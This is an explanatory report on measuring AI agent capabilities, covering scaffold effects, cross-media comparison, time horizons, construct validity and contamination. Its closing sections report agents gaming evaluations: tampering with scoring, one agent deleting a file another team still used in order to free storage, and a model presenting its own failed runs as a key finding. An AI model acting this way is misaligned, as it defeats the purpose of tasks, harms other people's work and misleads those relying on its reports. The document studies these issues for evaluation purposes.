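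The problem was worst on Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely model rankings from two scaffolds would match. Their estimate was 0.151 for this benchmark and 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. A buyer choosing a model for an office agent therefore has reason to be cautious about rankings from somebody else's scaffold. But the Online Mind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 0.004 to 0.577, because HAL used only two scaffolds on that benchmark.

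Across all nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues couldn't tell whether models or scaffolds varied more. This is a weaker result for models than Bulut's, but most of HAL's scaffolds appear on few benchmarks, so HAL provides little information about their general effects.

A scaffold can also raise every model's score equally, which wouldn't change their ranking but could change the decision of a regulator who uses a fixed capability threshold. Princeton's SAgE team reports on its *HAL* leaderboard page that Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on CORE-Bench Hard with a scaffold using Claude Code than with the team's own CORE-Agent. With the new scaffold, the model scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved. The team has since stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to concentrate on measuring agents' reliability.

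### A fixed reference scaffold

The cheapest remedy is to run every model in the same scaffold. SWE-bench has mini-swe-agent for this purpose, and Terminal-Bench has Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of a SWE-bench Verified run at $350 to $500, so testing ten models in one scaffold would cost $3,500 to $5,000.

Comparisons between models in a reference scaffold seem to hold fairly well in other scaffolds, at least for terminal tasks. Bulut estimated model effects without any Terminus 2 runs and found that, for 25 models, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the same models' abilities in Terminus 2. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, both in Terminus 2 and in their developers' own scaffolds. The range of the estimated model effects was about five times as wide as the range of the scaffold effects.

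But results from one scaffold don't show what a model would achieve with better support. Shi and colleagues found that Terminus 2 makes an agent plan, act and finish in sequence, without a built-in step for checking and correcting its work. GPT-5.4 gave up on difficult tasks more often in Terminus 2 than in Codex. If the missing step hurts other models less, testing every model in Terminus 2 puts GPT-5.4 at a disadvantage.

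A good reference scaffold should therefore bring every model about equally close to its best result. *When Agents Fail* (2026) measures this directly and finds that the OpenCode scaffold came closest overall, with similar results for all three models compared. New models could change that, particularly if their developers train them to work in one scaffold.

### Each model's best scaffold

Another option is to report each model's highest score in any scaffold. This is closer to what a buyer could achieve with enough effort, and it avoids penalising a model for a reference scaffold that doesn't suit it. But it doesn't show how much of the score comes from the model.

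The highest score also tends to be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good for a model and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will then be, on average, about 3.5 points above the model's true average. For the same reason, a model tested in ten scaffolds has an advantage over one tested in two.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this bias by choosing the scaffold on some tasks and measuring the result on others. It ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office, software and other work tasks. No scaffold was best for every model. Choosing a separate scaffold for each model, instead of the best shared one, raised the share of tasks completed in full by only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points and hardly changed the average score. But a badly matched scaffold could lower a model's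 score much more. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 in its best scaffold and 25.9 in its worst.

The best scaffold also depends on what the buyer wants. On *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 73% of tasks in one scaffold at $8.54 per task, and on 66% in another at $4.39. A firm that can easily correct a failed expense claim might prefer the cheaper scaffold.

### Crossed designs and their cost

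A crossed design runs several models in the same set of scaffolds. Testers can then estimate the effects of the model, the scaffold and each particular pairing of the two, and can use repeated runs to separate the pairing effects from chance. Finding each model's best scaffold requires much the same runs, so a tester who has done them may as well publish the full table of results.

This approach is expensive. By Ge and colleagues' figures, testing ten models in each of seven scaffolds would cost $24,500 to $35,000 for one run per pairing, and three times as much for three runs. The results would still cover only one benchmark.

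A tester can skip some model-scaffold pairs if the remaining ones share enough models and scaffolds. Bulut simulated leaderboards with 15 models and 6 scaffolds in which only 30% or 60% of the pairs had results. Testing more pairs improved the predictions for untested ones, while raising the number of tasks from 200 to 500 helped little. But when the standard deviation of the effects specific to each pair was 1 logit instead of 0.3, the average error in the predicted success rate rose from about 5 percentage points to 14 or 15.

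Shorter tests would save more money. An adaptive test matches each task to the current estimate of the agent's ability. In Bulut's trial, ability estimates from 25 such tasks correlated at 0.98 with estimates from all 500. If every task cost the same, 70 short tests would cost about $1,200 to $1,750.

This shortcut assumes that a scaffold makes every task easier or harder by the same amount. Hardy and colleagues' results cast doubt on that, because they estimate an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more between scaffolds than between models. A new scaffold could be unusually good at the 25 chosen tasks and ordinary at the rest. Short tests are therefore safer for scaffolds similar to those used to produce the difficulty ratings.

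### Scaffolds that use several models

All these methods work best when each agent has one known model. An office agent might use one model to read screenshots, another to plan and a third to check the finished claim. Its scaffold selects the model for each step, so a single model effect is no longer clearly defined.

Ge and colleagues leave out agents that use several models and agents whose model is unknown. Bulut keeps both, treating the 23 SWE-bench runs that use several models as sharing one "ensemble" model and each of the 34 runs with an undisclosed model as having a different model. Leaving out both groups lowers the scaffold's share across the leaderboard from 38% to 24%.

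Ge and colleagues suggest giving each combination of models its own ability. That would work if the same combination ran in several scaffolds, but developers often build a combination and its scaffold together. To find out what the planning model contributes, a tester would have to replace it while keeping the other models and the scaffold fixed, then do the same for each of the others. With three roles and four candidate models for each, there are 64 combinations to test in every scaffold.

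## Comparing agents that work in text, on screens and in the physical world

A scaffold can connect a model to a terminal, a screen or a robot arm, and agents that work in different media usually take different tests. If each agent passed 70% of its own test, they would be equally able only if the tests were equally hard. No agent has taken more than one of these tests, so the scores don't show whether they are equally hard.

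### What differs between the tests

The coding agent reads exact text, while the office agent has to find a button in a screenshot and the robot has to locate a box in camera images. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (Mokaria, Raj et al., 2026) describes three ways to give a model visual information. A separate tool can describe the image in words, an encoder can convert the image into the language model's embedding space, or the model can take in text and images together from the start. Describing an image in words loses detail, so an office agent that works this way may fail because the description left out a greyed-out button, even if its model could have chosen the right action from a full description.

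Actions also differ in how reliably they are carried out. A terminal command runs exactly as the coding agent wrote it, but a mouse click can miss its target. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), OSWorld's developers traced 75% of failed examples on their test of screen operation to inaccurate clicks. Agents have improved since then, but a low score on a screen test can still reflect poor aim more than poor understanding.

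A coding agent's files don't change while it thinks, but a box on a conveyor belt keeps moving, so a robot that chooses the right movement two seconds late still fails.

Finally, testers prefer tasks that are easy to run and score. METR expects this to make benchmarks easier than real work in the same field, but doesn't know by how much. If the coding test contains only difficult bug reports and the robot test contains only boxes that suit the gripper, scoring 70% on the coding test is a greater achievement than scoring 70% on the robot test.

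### Linking two scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Tests can also be linked through shared tasks. Suppose two groups of agents take different tests that have three tasks in common. These tasks have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 in the first group's analysis and −1, 0 and 1 in the second's. Adding 1 to every ability and difficulty from the second analysis puts both groups on the first scale.

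This works only if the shared tasks pose the same problem to both groups. Filing an expense claim through a programming interface has the same result as filing it with a mouse, but only the second requires an agent to find the buttons on the screen.

Linking through shared agents requires agents that can take both tests. In this invented example, two general-purpose agents can answer written questions and also control a robot:

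| | Ability on text scale | Ability on robot scale |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Agent B | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Going from agent A to agent B adds 1.0 on the text scale and 0.6 on the robot scale, so the slope is 0.6. Agent A then fixes the intercept at −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1:

robot ability = 0.6 × text ability − 1.1

The line fits both agents perfectly because a line can be drawn through any two points. A third agent can test it. If agent C has a text ability of 3.0, the line predicts a robot ability of 0.7. A measured value close to 0.7 would support the line. A value of −0.4 would mean that the relationship is curved, that the two abilities are partly separate or that one of the measurements is wrong, and finding out which would take more agents.

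Small errors also grow outside the measured range. For an agent with a text ability of 4.0, the line predicts a robot ability of 1.3. If the estimate of agent B's robot ability is off by up to 0.3 in either direction, the prediction could be anything from 0.4 to 2.2.

Even if a line fits the scores of many agents on two tests, it only predicts one score from the other. Psychometricians reserve the term "equating" for tests of the same ability, where it makes no difference which test somebody takes. A text test and a robot test don't meet this condition, because a firm that needs boxes moved can't use the text test in place of the robot test.

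Often two agents have no task in common that could link their scores. The warehouse robot's controller returns only motor commands, so it can't answer an exam question, and the coding agent has no arm to pick up a box. A tester could give the coding agent an arm through a tool that accepts commands such as "pick up the box", but that would create a new agent whose success depends partly on the tool. If the same language model plans a robot's steps and also runs in a text agent, the shared model may help to compare the two systems' planning, but it provides no link for gripping.

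### Human time as a common unit

People can take both kinds of test, so their results can link the two when no agent has taken both. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long those people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR measured horizons on a set of 228 software tasks. Several engineers attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid measurement and used an expert's figure instead. The models attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve for each model:

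log-odds of success = α − β log₂(human time)

With α = 3, β = 0.6 and time in minutes, the log-odds of success reach zero at log₂(time) = 5, so the model's 50% horizon is 32 minutes. On tasks that take people 64 minutes, its chance of success is about 35%. Its 80% horizon is about 6.5 minutes, which is the more useful figure for a buyer who needs reliable results.

In METR's original study, time horizons doubled about every 7 months, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities kept growing exponentially. Models remained weaker at tasks requiring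 judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Individual horizons are uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore better established than the individual horizons needed to compare the coding agent with the office agent.

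### Where human time stops tracking difficulty

A time horizon is a useful unit only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and comparing it with the time people take. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range of task lengths but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

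The relationship is far weaker in office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers judged the answers of 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks that consist at least partly of text. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a human lowered the log-odds of a usable answer by only 0.27. On METR's original software tasks, the same increase lowered the log-odds of success by about 2.0, based on an average slope of 0.6 per doubling.

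| Task set | Success on a task | Success on a task that takes people ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original software tasks | 60% | 17% |
| Mertens and colleagues' text tasks | 60% | 53% |

When the curve is this flat, small errors change the horizon a lot. Mertens and colleagues' curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours, but raising the log-odds by 0.1 would move the crossing to about 235 hours. The slope is also well below 0.25 per doubling, the minimum METR set for a meaningful horizon when it compared domains. In about half the job families, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. For much office work, a plain success rate is therefore more informative than a time horizon.

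### Time horizons outside software

In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated horizons from existing benchmarks:

| Domain | Finding in mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | Horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | Horizons 40 to 100 times shorter, but growing at similar rates |
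| Tesla's self-driving software | Horizon doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video length says too little about difficulty to give a horizon |

The screen figures are particularly uncertain. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success falls with human time as steeply as on METR's software tasks. The results of Mertens and colleagues show how wrong this assumption can be in another kind of work. The ratios may also have changed since 2025.

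The video result suggests that length should not be used as a measure of difficulty just because it is easy to obtain. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than 2 minutes and still answered 67.4% correctly on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A person can also skip to the relevant part of a video, so its length is a poor guide even to how long a person would need for the task.

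Results on benchmarks and on real work can differ within a single domain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios show how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. They don't measure an error in METR's own results, because the companies measured different tasks and Naam derived the METR-based figures from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares its horizons to the work of a new employee or an outside contractor, because an experienced employee who knows the project would need less time.

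### Calibration to the human population

Romero and colleagues use the share of people who can do a task instead of the time they need. They estimate that share for the world's population and check their scales against it in four steps:

1. They collect text questions with known human success rates from five sources, including school tests and tests of reasoning.
2. A language model rates each question's demands with the ADeLe rubrics.
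3. A language model receives the question, the success rate and a description of the people tested, and estimates the success rate for the whole world. It should allow for age, schooling, language and forgetting, among other things.
4. They convert this estimate into a difficulty level and compare it with the rubric's level.

To check the third step, they gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asked them to estimate the rate for everyone tested. The table compares these estimates with a baseline that uses the subgroup's rate unchanged.

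| Test | Correlation with the true rates: subgroup's rate unchanged | Correlation: models' estimates | Models' average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAR (reasoning) | 0.95 | 0.92–0.98 | 3–4 points |
| TIMSS (school mathematics and science) | 0.83 | About 0.5–0.7 | 12–16 points |

On ICAR, the models' estimates were good, with a lower average error than the 7 points for the unchanged rates. On TIMSS, the models' estimates tracked the true rates less well than the unchanged rates did. The check was also easier than the real task, because each subgroup was part of the group whose result the models had to estimate. Extrapolating to people in countries that never took the test could be much less accurate.

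The final comparison suggested that the rubrics' levels are not equally far apart, although ADeLe assumes that success becomes ten times rarer with each level. Romero and colleagues estimated a factor of about 32 for volume, 5 for knowledge and 1 for comprehension and spatial reasoning. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would then succeed for volume, compared with one in 130 for knowledge. A factor of 1 would mean that the highest level is no harder for people than the lowest. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the high-level questions are too easy, but the language models may also have failed to detect real differences in difficulty.

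After recalibration, Romero and colleagues conclude that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This conclusion depends directly on the estimated factors, so it is only as reliable as the extrapolation.

Even if the method covered physical tasks, it would hardly distinguish a clumsy robot from a skilful one, because its scale is based on how rare an ability is among people. If 95% of people can put a mug on a shelf, the task has level −log₁₀(0.95), or about 0.02. Opening a door, folding a towel and most warehouse work would also be close to 0.

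### Does ability in one medium predict ability in another?

A text score could still help a firm choose an office agent if models that reason well about text also reason well about images. Researchers test this by presenting the same question in several forms. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned written problems into pictures of the text, and every model tested did worse on the pictures. The paper separates the loss from misreading from a further loss in reasoning. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems as text, 76% from text extracted from the pictures, and 65% directly from the pictures. Misreading then accounts for 4 points of the loss, and the other 11 are lost in reasoning, even though the model can read nearly all the words.

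van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, also found that models gave inconsistent answers to the same content as text, as an image and as a mixture, even after allowing for reading errors. Colour and resolution affected performance, but the font did not. Models were more consistent when their internal vectors for the text and image versions were more alike. This is only a hint about the cause, because, as *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) points out, comparisons of whole vectors don't isolate the parts that carry the answer.

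Sound can cause similar failures. In an example from *XModBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the sound of a didgeridoo when the possible answers were words, but could not pick out the matching picture.

*TokenSwap* (2026) found that the accuracy models lose when images are mixed into text varies with the kind of model. Reasoning models lost 10.1 percentage points on average, while other models often lost more than 15. If every model lost the same amount, text scores would still predict their order with images. Unequal losses can change the gaps between models. For example, if a reasoning model scores 85% on text and loses 10 points, and another model scores 82% and loses 18, the reasoning model's lead grows from 3 points to 11.

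Skill with images may not be enough to operate a screen either. In Epoch AI's second component, which was only borderline significant, skill at operating computers went with weakness in vision. A firm choosing an office agent should therefore trust a test of computer use more than a text test or a general vision test.

### The same controller in different robots

Robots are hard to compare even with one another, because success depends on both the robot's body and its controller (the model and software that choose its movements). As with models and scaffolds, testers can separate the effects of the two by running several controllers in several bodies. But many combinations can't run. For example, a controller trained to set the angles of seven joints doesn't produce commands that a robot with two wheels and a suction cup can use.

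A person who operates each robot remotely can provide a reference point. In this invented example, the same controller runs in two robot arms:

| Boxes packed correctly | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| Person operating the arm remotely | 95% | 60% |
| Controller | 57% | 57% |
| Controller's result as a share of the person's | 60% | 95% |

The controller has the same success rate on both arms, but the person's results suggest different remedies. Arm A probably needs a better controller, while arm B may need a better gripper. A controller that reacts faster could still do better than the person, because remote operators work with camera images and delays.

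### Which abilities can share a scale

| Quality | Comparison between media | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning demands | Possible if raters apply the same rubric to every task | Demand level, for example for planning |
| Reliability | Possible if the conditions and number of attempts are stated | Chance of succeeding several times in a row |
| Human time | Useful only where longer tasks are also harder for the agents | Minutes or hours |
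| Motor precision | Only between agents that perform comparable movements | Placement error in millimetres |
| Reaction speed | Only between agents on tasks that don't wait for them | Delay in milliseconds |

Agents that work in text, on screens and in the physical world can be scored for planning on one scale, because fixing a bug, filing a claim and packing an order can all require several steps in the right sequence. The score has to come from tasks that each agent can perform, and a failed task may not mean poor planning, since a robot can plan correctly and still drop a box.

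Motor precision has no equivalent for the coding agent. The office agent has to aim its mouse, but an error of ten pixels can't be converted into millimetres of gripper error. The OECD's robotics scales provide levels for physical skills, but they don't make a mouse click comparable with a grip.

How long a task takes a person doesn't show how fast an agent can react. Nguyen and Fithian note that time horizons ignore how long the AI takes. If a person can pick up a box in five seconds and a robot needs ten minutes, the robot would still get full credit for a five-second task, although it would be useless beside a moving conveyor belt.

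## Testing whether a profile measures the capability it names

A planning score is useful for comparing the coding agent, the office agent and the robot only if it reflects planning. It might instead reflect how well each agent follows long instructions, or whether the test questions were in its model's training data. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability it is named after. Nobody can observe planning directly, so evidence of construct validity has to come from how scores on several tests relate to one another and to performance on real work.

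### Agreement, divergence and prediction

Suppose a firm gives a large group of office agents two planning tests and a test of reading small print in screenshots. It also records how often each agent completes the firm's own multi-step jobs. The table shows two invented sets of correlations.

| Pair of results | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning expense claims and planning business trips | 0.80 | 0.80 |
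| Planning expense claims and reading small print | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Planning expense claims and the firm's multi-step jobs | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In both cases the two planning tests agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. Only case 1 also shows discriminant validity, meaning that the planning tests diverge from the reading test. In case 2 the planning score predicts the firm's jobs just as well, but the reading score probably would too, so the firm has no reason to call what it measured "planning".

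*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis by Ryan Kearns, examines how closely the results of 4,395 open language models agree across 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that were once difficult for AI. Rank correlations between sets ranged from 0.11, for a set about sports and one called "Web of lies", to 0.93, for two sets that involve recalling details from a list. The average over all pairs was 0.64, so most sets agreed fairly well even with sets meant to test something else.

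Tests can also agree because they share a format. A model that handles multiple-choice questions badly will do badly on all 19 sets, and an agent that can't find the buttons in an accounts program will do badly on two planning tests that both use that program. Agreement between tests in different formats is therefore better evidence.

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of this kind. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in how benchmarks define what they measure, choose tasks and score answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Epoch AI, which also reviews benchmarks, had just graded one as verified and three as flawed, according to the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*. It could not reach a verdict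 on four others because they had published too little information.

### A model of size, capability and error

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for capabilities behind a table of scores. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden capabilities plus an error. The weights, called loadings, show how strongly each test reflects each capability. The error includes anything specific to one test, such as confusing instructions.

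Kearns compares factor analysis with observational scaling laws, a method Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. The method treats principal components of benchmark scores as capabilities and uses them to predict other results. It has no error term, so a quirk of one benchmark can become part of a model's estimated capability.

Neither method separates capability from size, meaning the number of parameters in a model. Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so what looks like a general ability could be little more than size. Kearns therefore proposes a "structured capabilities model", which has two parts:

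capability = weight × log(size) + remainder

transformed score = loading₁ × capability₁ + … + loading₅ × capability₅ + error

A model's size influences each capability but doesn't determine it, because two models of the same size can differ in the part of a capability that size doesn't explain. Kearns set the number of capabilities at five by counting the factors that explained more variation than factors from random data would.

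The transformation allows for guessing and for the fact that scores can't exceed 100%:

transformed score = log((score − chance) / (1 − score))

On questions with two options, chance is 50%. A score of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25), or 0, while 60% becomes −1.39 and 90% becomes 1.39. Kearns also rescales the result for each set of questions. The formula is undefined for scores at or below chance, so these need separate treatment.

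### Does size explain the general factor?

Kearns fitted several versions of the model to the same data. In the table, RMSEA measures how far a model is from reproducing the correlations in the data. Lower is better, and psychologists usually accept values up to 0.10. AIC falls as the data become more likely under the model and rises with each extra parameter. Lower is better here too, but the AIC of the untransformed version isn't comparable with the others.

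| | Factor analysis, original scores | Factor analysis, transformed scores | Structured model, transformed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes size | No | No | Yes |
| Shared variation explained by the two largest factors | 72% and 16% | 41% and 37% | 41% and 36% |
| RMSEA | 0.088 | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| AIC | Not comparable | 222,038 | 218,743 |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for size, and that including size shows that the factor is an illusion. The figures don't support the second claim, because the factor disappears once the scores are transformed, whether or not the analysis includes size. Also, when Kearns removed the effect of size from each set of questions separately, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but not most of it.

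Adding size improves the AIC considerably with only five extra parameters. The slightly worse RMSEA probably comes from the added requirement that size affect scores only through the five capabilities.

It is also unclear what to call these capabilities. The second-largest factor has high loadings on sarcasm, humorous names and judgements about causes, and moderate ones on logical deduction. Kearns suggests that it involves reasoning steps and "semantic intuition", but he chose this description after seeing the loadings, and somebody else might choose another. In a confirmatory analysis, researchers specify in advance which tests should reflect which capability. Kearns recounts that Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried this with categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. They could not get an acceptable fit, so they instead used a general factor plus one that mixed reading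 and writing with specialised knowledge.

### Predicting a set of questions left out

To test prediction, Kearns left out one of the 19 sets at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the weakest 80% of models on the missing set to learn how scores on it depend on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. Evaluators often want to make this kind of prediction about the next, stronger model. The errors below are average squared errors on the transformed scale. The last column leaves out "Temporal sequences", which had the largest errors.

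| Prediction based on | All 19 sets | Without "Temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Size alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model predicted better than size alone on every set, so the capabilities contain information that size doesn't. Its advantage over observational scaling laws is much less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 sets, but about 70% of the difference in the averages comes from one set, "Temporal sequences". Kearns reports that the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637), using a test that treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. Comparing the methods set by set suits the data better, but the difference still isn't significant (p is about 0.18).

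The experiment also leaves out the version of factor analysis with the best RMSEA, which uses transformed scores without size, so it can't show whether including size improved the predictions. All 19 sets are multiple choice and come from one benchmark, so success here is weak evidence that the capabilities would predict how well an office agent files claims.

### Equal ability, unequal success on one item

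A test that measures planning well in one family of models may measure it differently in another. Suppose the office agents run on models from two families, and an expense test includes an expense claim with a hotel bill in two currencies. The rest of the test gives both families an ability of 1.0. When the tester analyses all the agents together, the hotel claim has a difficulty of 1.0.

| | Ability on the other claims | Expected success on this claim | Actual success |
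|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 1.0 | 50% | 80% |
| Family B | 1.0 | 50% | 20% |

The claim has a difficulty of about −0.4 for family A and 2.4 for family B, so no single difficulty fits both. This item therefore violates measurement invariance, the condition that a test works the same way for every group. Psychometricians call this problem differential item functioning.

A tester can check each item in four steps:

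1. Estimate every agent's ability from the other items.
2. Fit a model in which the log-odds of success equal ability minus difficulty, plus an effect for the agent's family.
3. Check whether the family effect is clearly different from zero, allowing for the number of items tested.
4. Find out why the item behaves differently before removing it.

The last step matters because an unequal result isn't always a fault in the test. If family B is bad at converting currencies and the firm's staff often travel abroad, the claim belongs in the test, perhaps under a separate ability. If family A does better only because it saw this hotel's receipts in training, the claim overstates what its agents can do.

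The method compares each item with the rest, so it can't detect an advantage that applies equally to all of them. If every item is one logit easier for family A, the analysis will give family A an extra logit of ability.

Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model with one set of loadings for models with 64 different architectures, which assumes invariance across architectures. This assumption is doubtful for agents, because Hardy and colleagues' results suggest that the relative difficulty of tasks depends on the scaffold.

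A difference between whole benchmarks is harder to interpret. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering but set a record in mathematics. If the Epoch Capabilities Index measures one ability, this result means that its benchmarks favour different models. If mathematics and software engineering are separate abilities, each benchmark may be measuring the intended ability well. A test of invariance must compare models that are equal in the ability an item is supposed to measure.

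### Test questions in the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions or answers from a test. If a model remembers the answers to a share c of the questions and would solve a share p of the others, its expected score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that has memorized a fifth of a test and can solve half of the remaining questions will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. In a basic item response model, that looks like about 0.4 logits of extra ability. If the memorized questions are spread evenly over the test, a check for invariance will barely detect the effect. Agreement between two tests doesn't rule out memorization either if the training data contained both.

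A better check is to test the model on new questions of the same kind, either written after its training ended or made by changing the names and numbers in old ones. A large drop in score suggests that the model memorised the old questions, although models can also be sensitive to harmless changes in wording. The new questions have to be as hard as the old ones, which the tester can check with models that could not have seen either set.

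Some benchmark developers add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI companies find the benchmark in their data and remove it. This works only if the companies look for the string. Other developers, such as the AI security company Gray Swan, keep their questions private. Even then, testing a model through its provider's servers reveals the questions to the provider.

### Few systems and many questions

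AI evaluators may have 30 systems and thousands of questions, whereas psychologists often have many people and a short test. According to Bulut, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that estimates of the questions' properties are poor with 30 test takers.

Suppose 30 systems attempt a question once each, and each has an even chance of success. Even if we know their abilities exactly, the 95% range for the question's difficulty extends about 1.96/√(30 × 0.25), or 0.7 logits, in either direction. If we estimate the difficulty separately for two families of 15 systems, the range for the difference is about 1.4 logits either way, so many real differences between families would go unnoticed. Adding more questions makes the estimate of each system's ability more precise, but not the estimate of this question's difficulty.

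Jiang and colleagues recommend simulating results from the fitted model and checking whether the analysis recovers the values used in the simulation. Bulut did this before estimating the effects of models and scaffolds. The check shows whether there are enough data, but it doesn't test whether real systems follow the fitted model.

Developers derive many models from the same few, so a large number of systems can be misleading. If the 30 systems are six groups of five near-copies, they provide little more information than six systems, and the range for the difficulty grows to about 1.6 logits either way. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591, partly by removing redundant ones. Kearns kept all 4,395 models with complete results, an average of about 69 per architecture, so his estimates are probably less certain than the number of models suggests.

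Companies also tend to release only models that do well in their own tests, which can make two abilities falsely appear separate. Suppose coding and office skills are unrelated among all the models a company trains, but it releases only those that are good at one or both. Every released model that is bad at coding must then be good at office work, so the two skills will be negatively correlated among released models.

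### Two models that tie on an index but not at work

The last of the firm's checks is whether a test predicts performance on work outside it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

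As Hong and colleagues explained after an earlier round in October, these percentages show how much of the rubric for human employees a model's work satisfies, not how often the model succeeds, and work that earns 65% still has to be rejected or revised. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark that asks for a single correct answer gives a model few opportunities to make this kind of mistake.

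The gap suggests that the index misses something that matters for Epoch AI's work, but it is only one comparison. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied, which fits their nearly equal index scores at the time. That round also had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% range for an average over 11 tasks is about 17 points in either direction, so the choice of tasks could just barely explain a gap of 17 points.

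The other model does better on another test of professional work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks, though they describe it as bad at software engineering. They chose tasks from 11 fields where they expect AI to have the most impact, including chip design, law and finance. Epoch AI's tasks include designing graphics and planning research. Both benchmarks may be good measures of the work they contain, but "ability to do real work" is too broad a name for either score. A firm that wants an agent to handle expense claims should test it on that task.

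### Successes that come from cheating

A profile counts successes, but an agent can sometimes register a success without doing the task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

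Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A test that checked only the free space would count this as a success.

Cheating can have a large effect on a comparison. Suppose two office agents each pass 70% of their test runs. The first cheats in 1% of all runs and the second in 40%, and every run with cheating passes. The first agent then passes 69% of all runs without cheating, and the second passes 30%.

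| | Passed | Passed by cheating | Passed honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 70% | 1% | 69% |
| Second agent | 70% | 40% | 30% |

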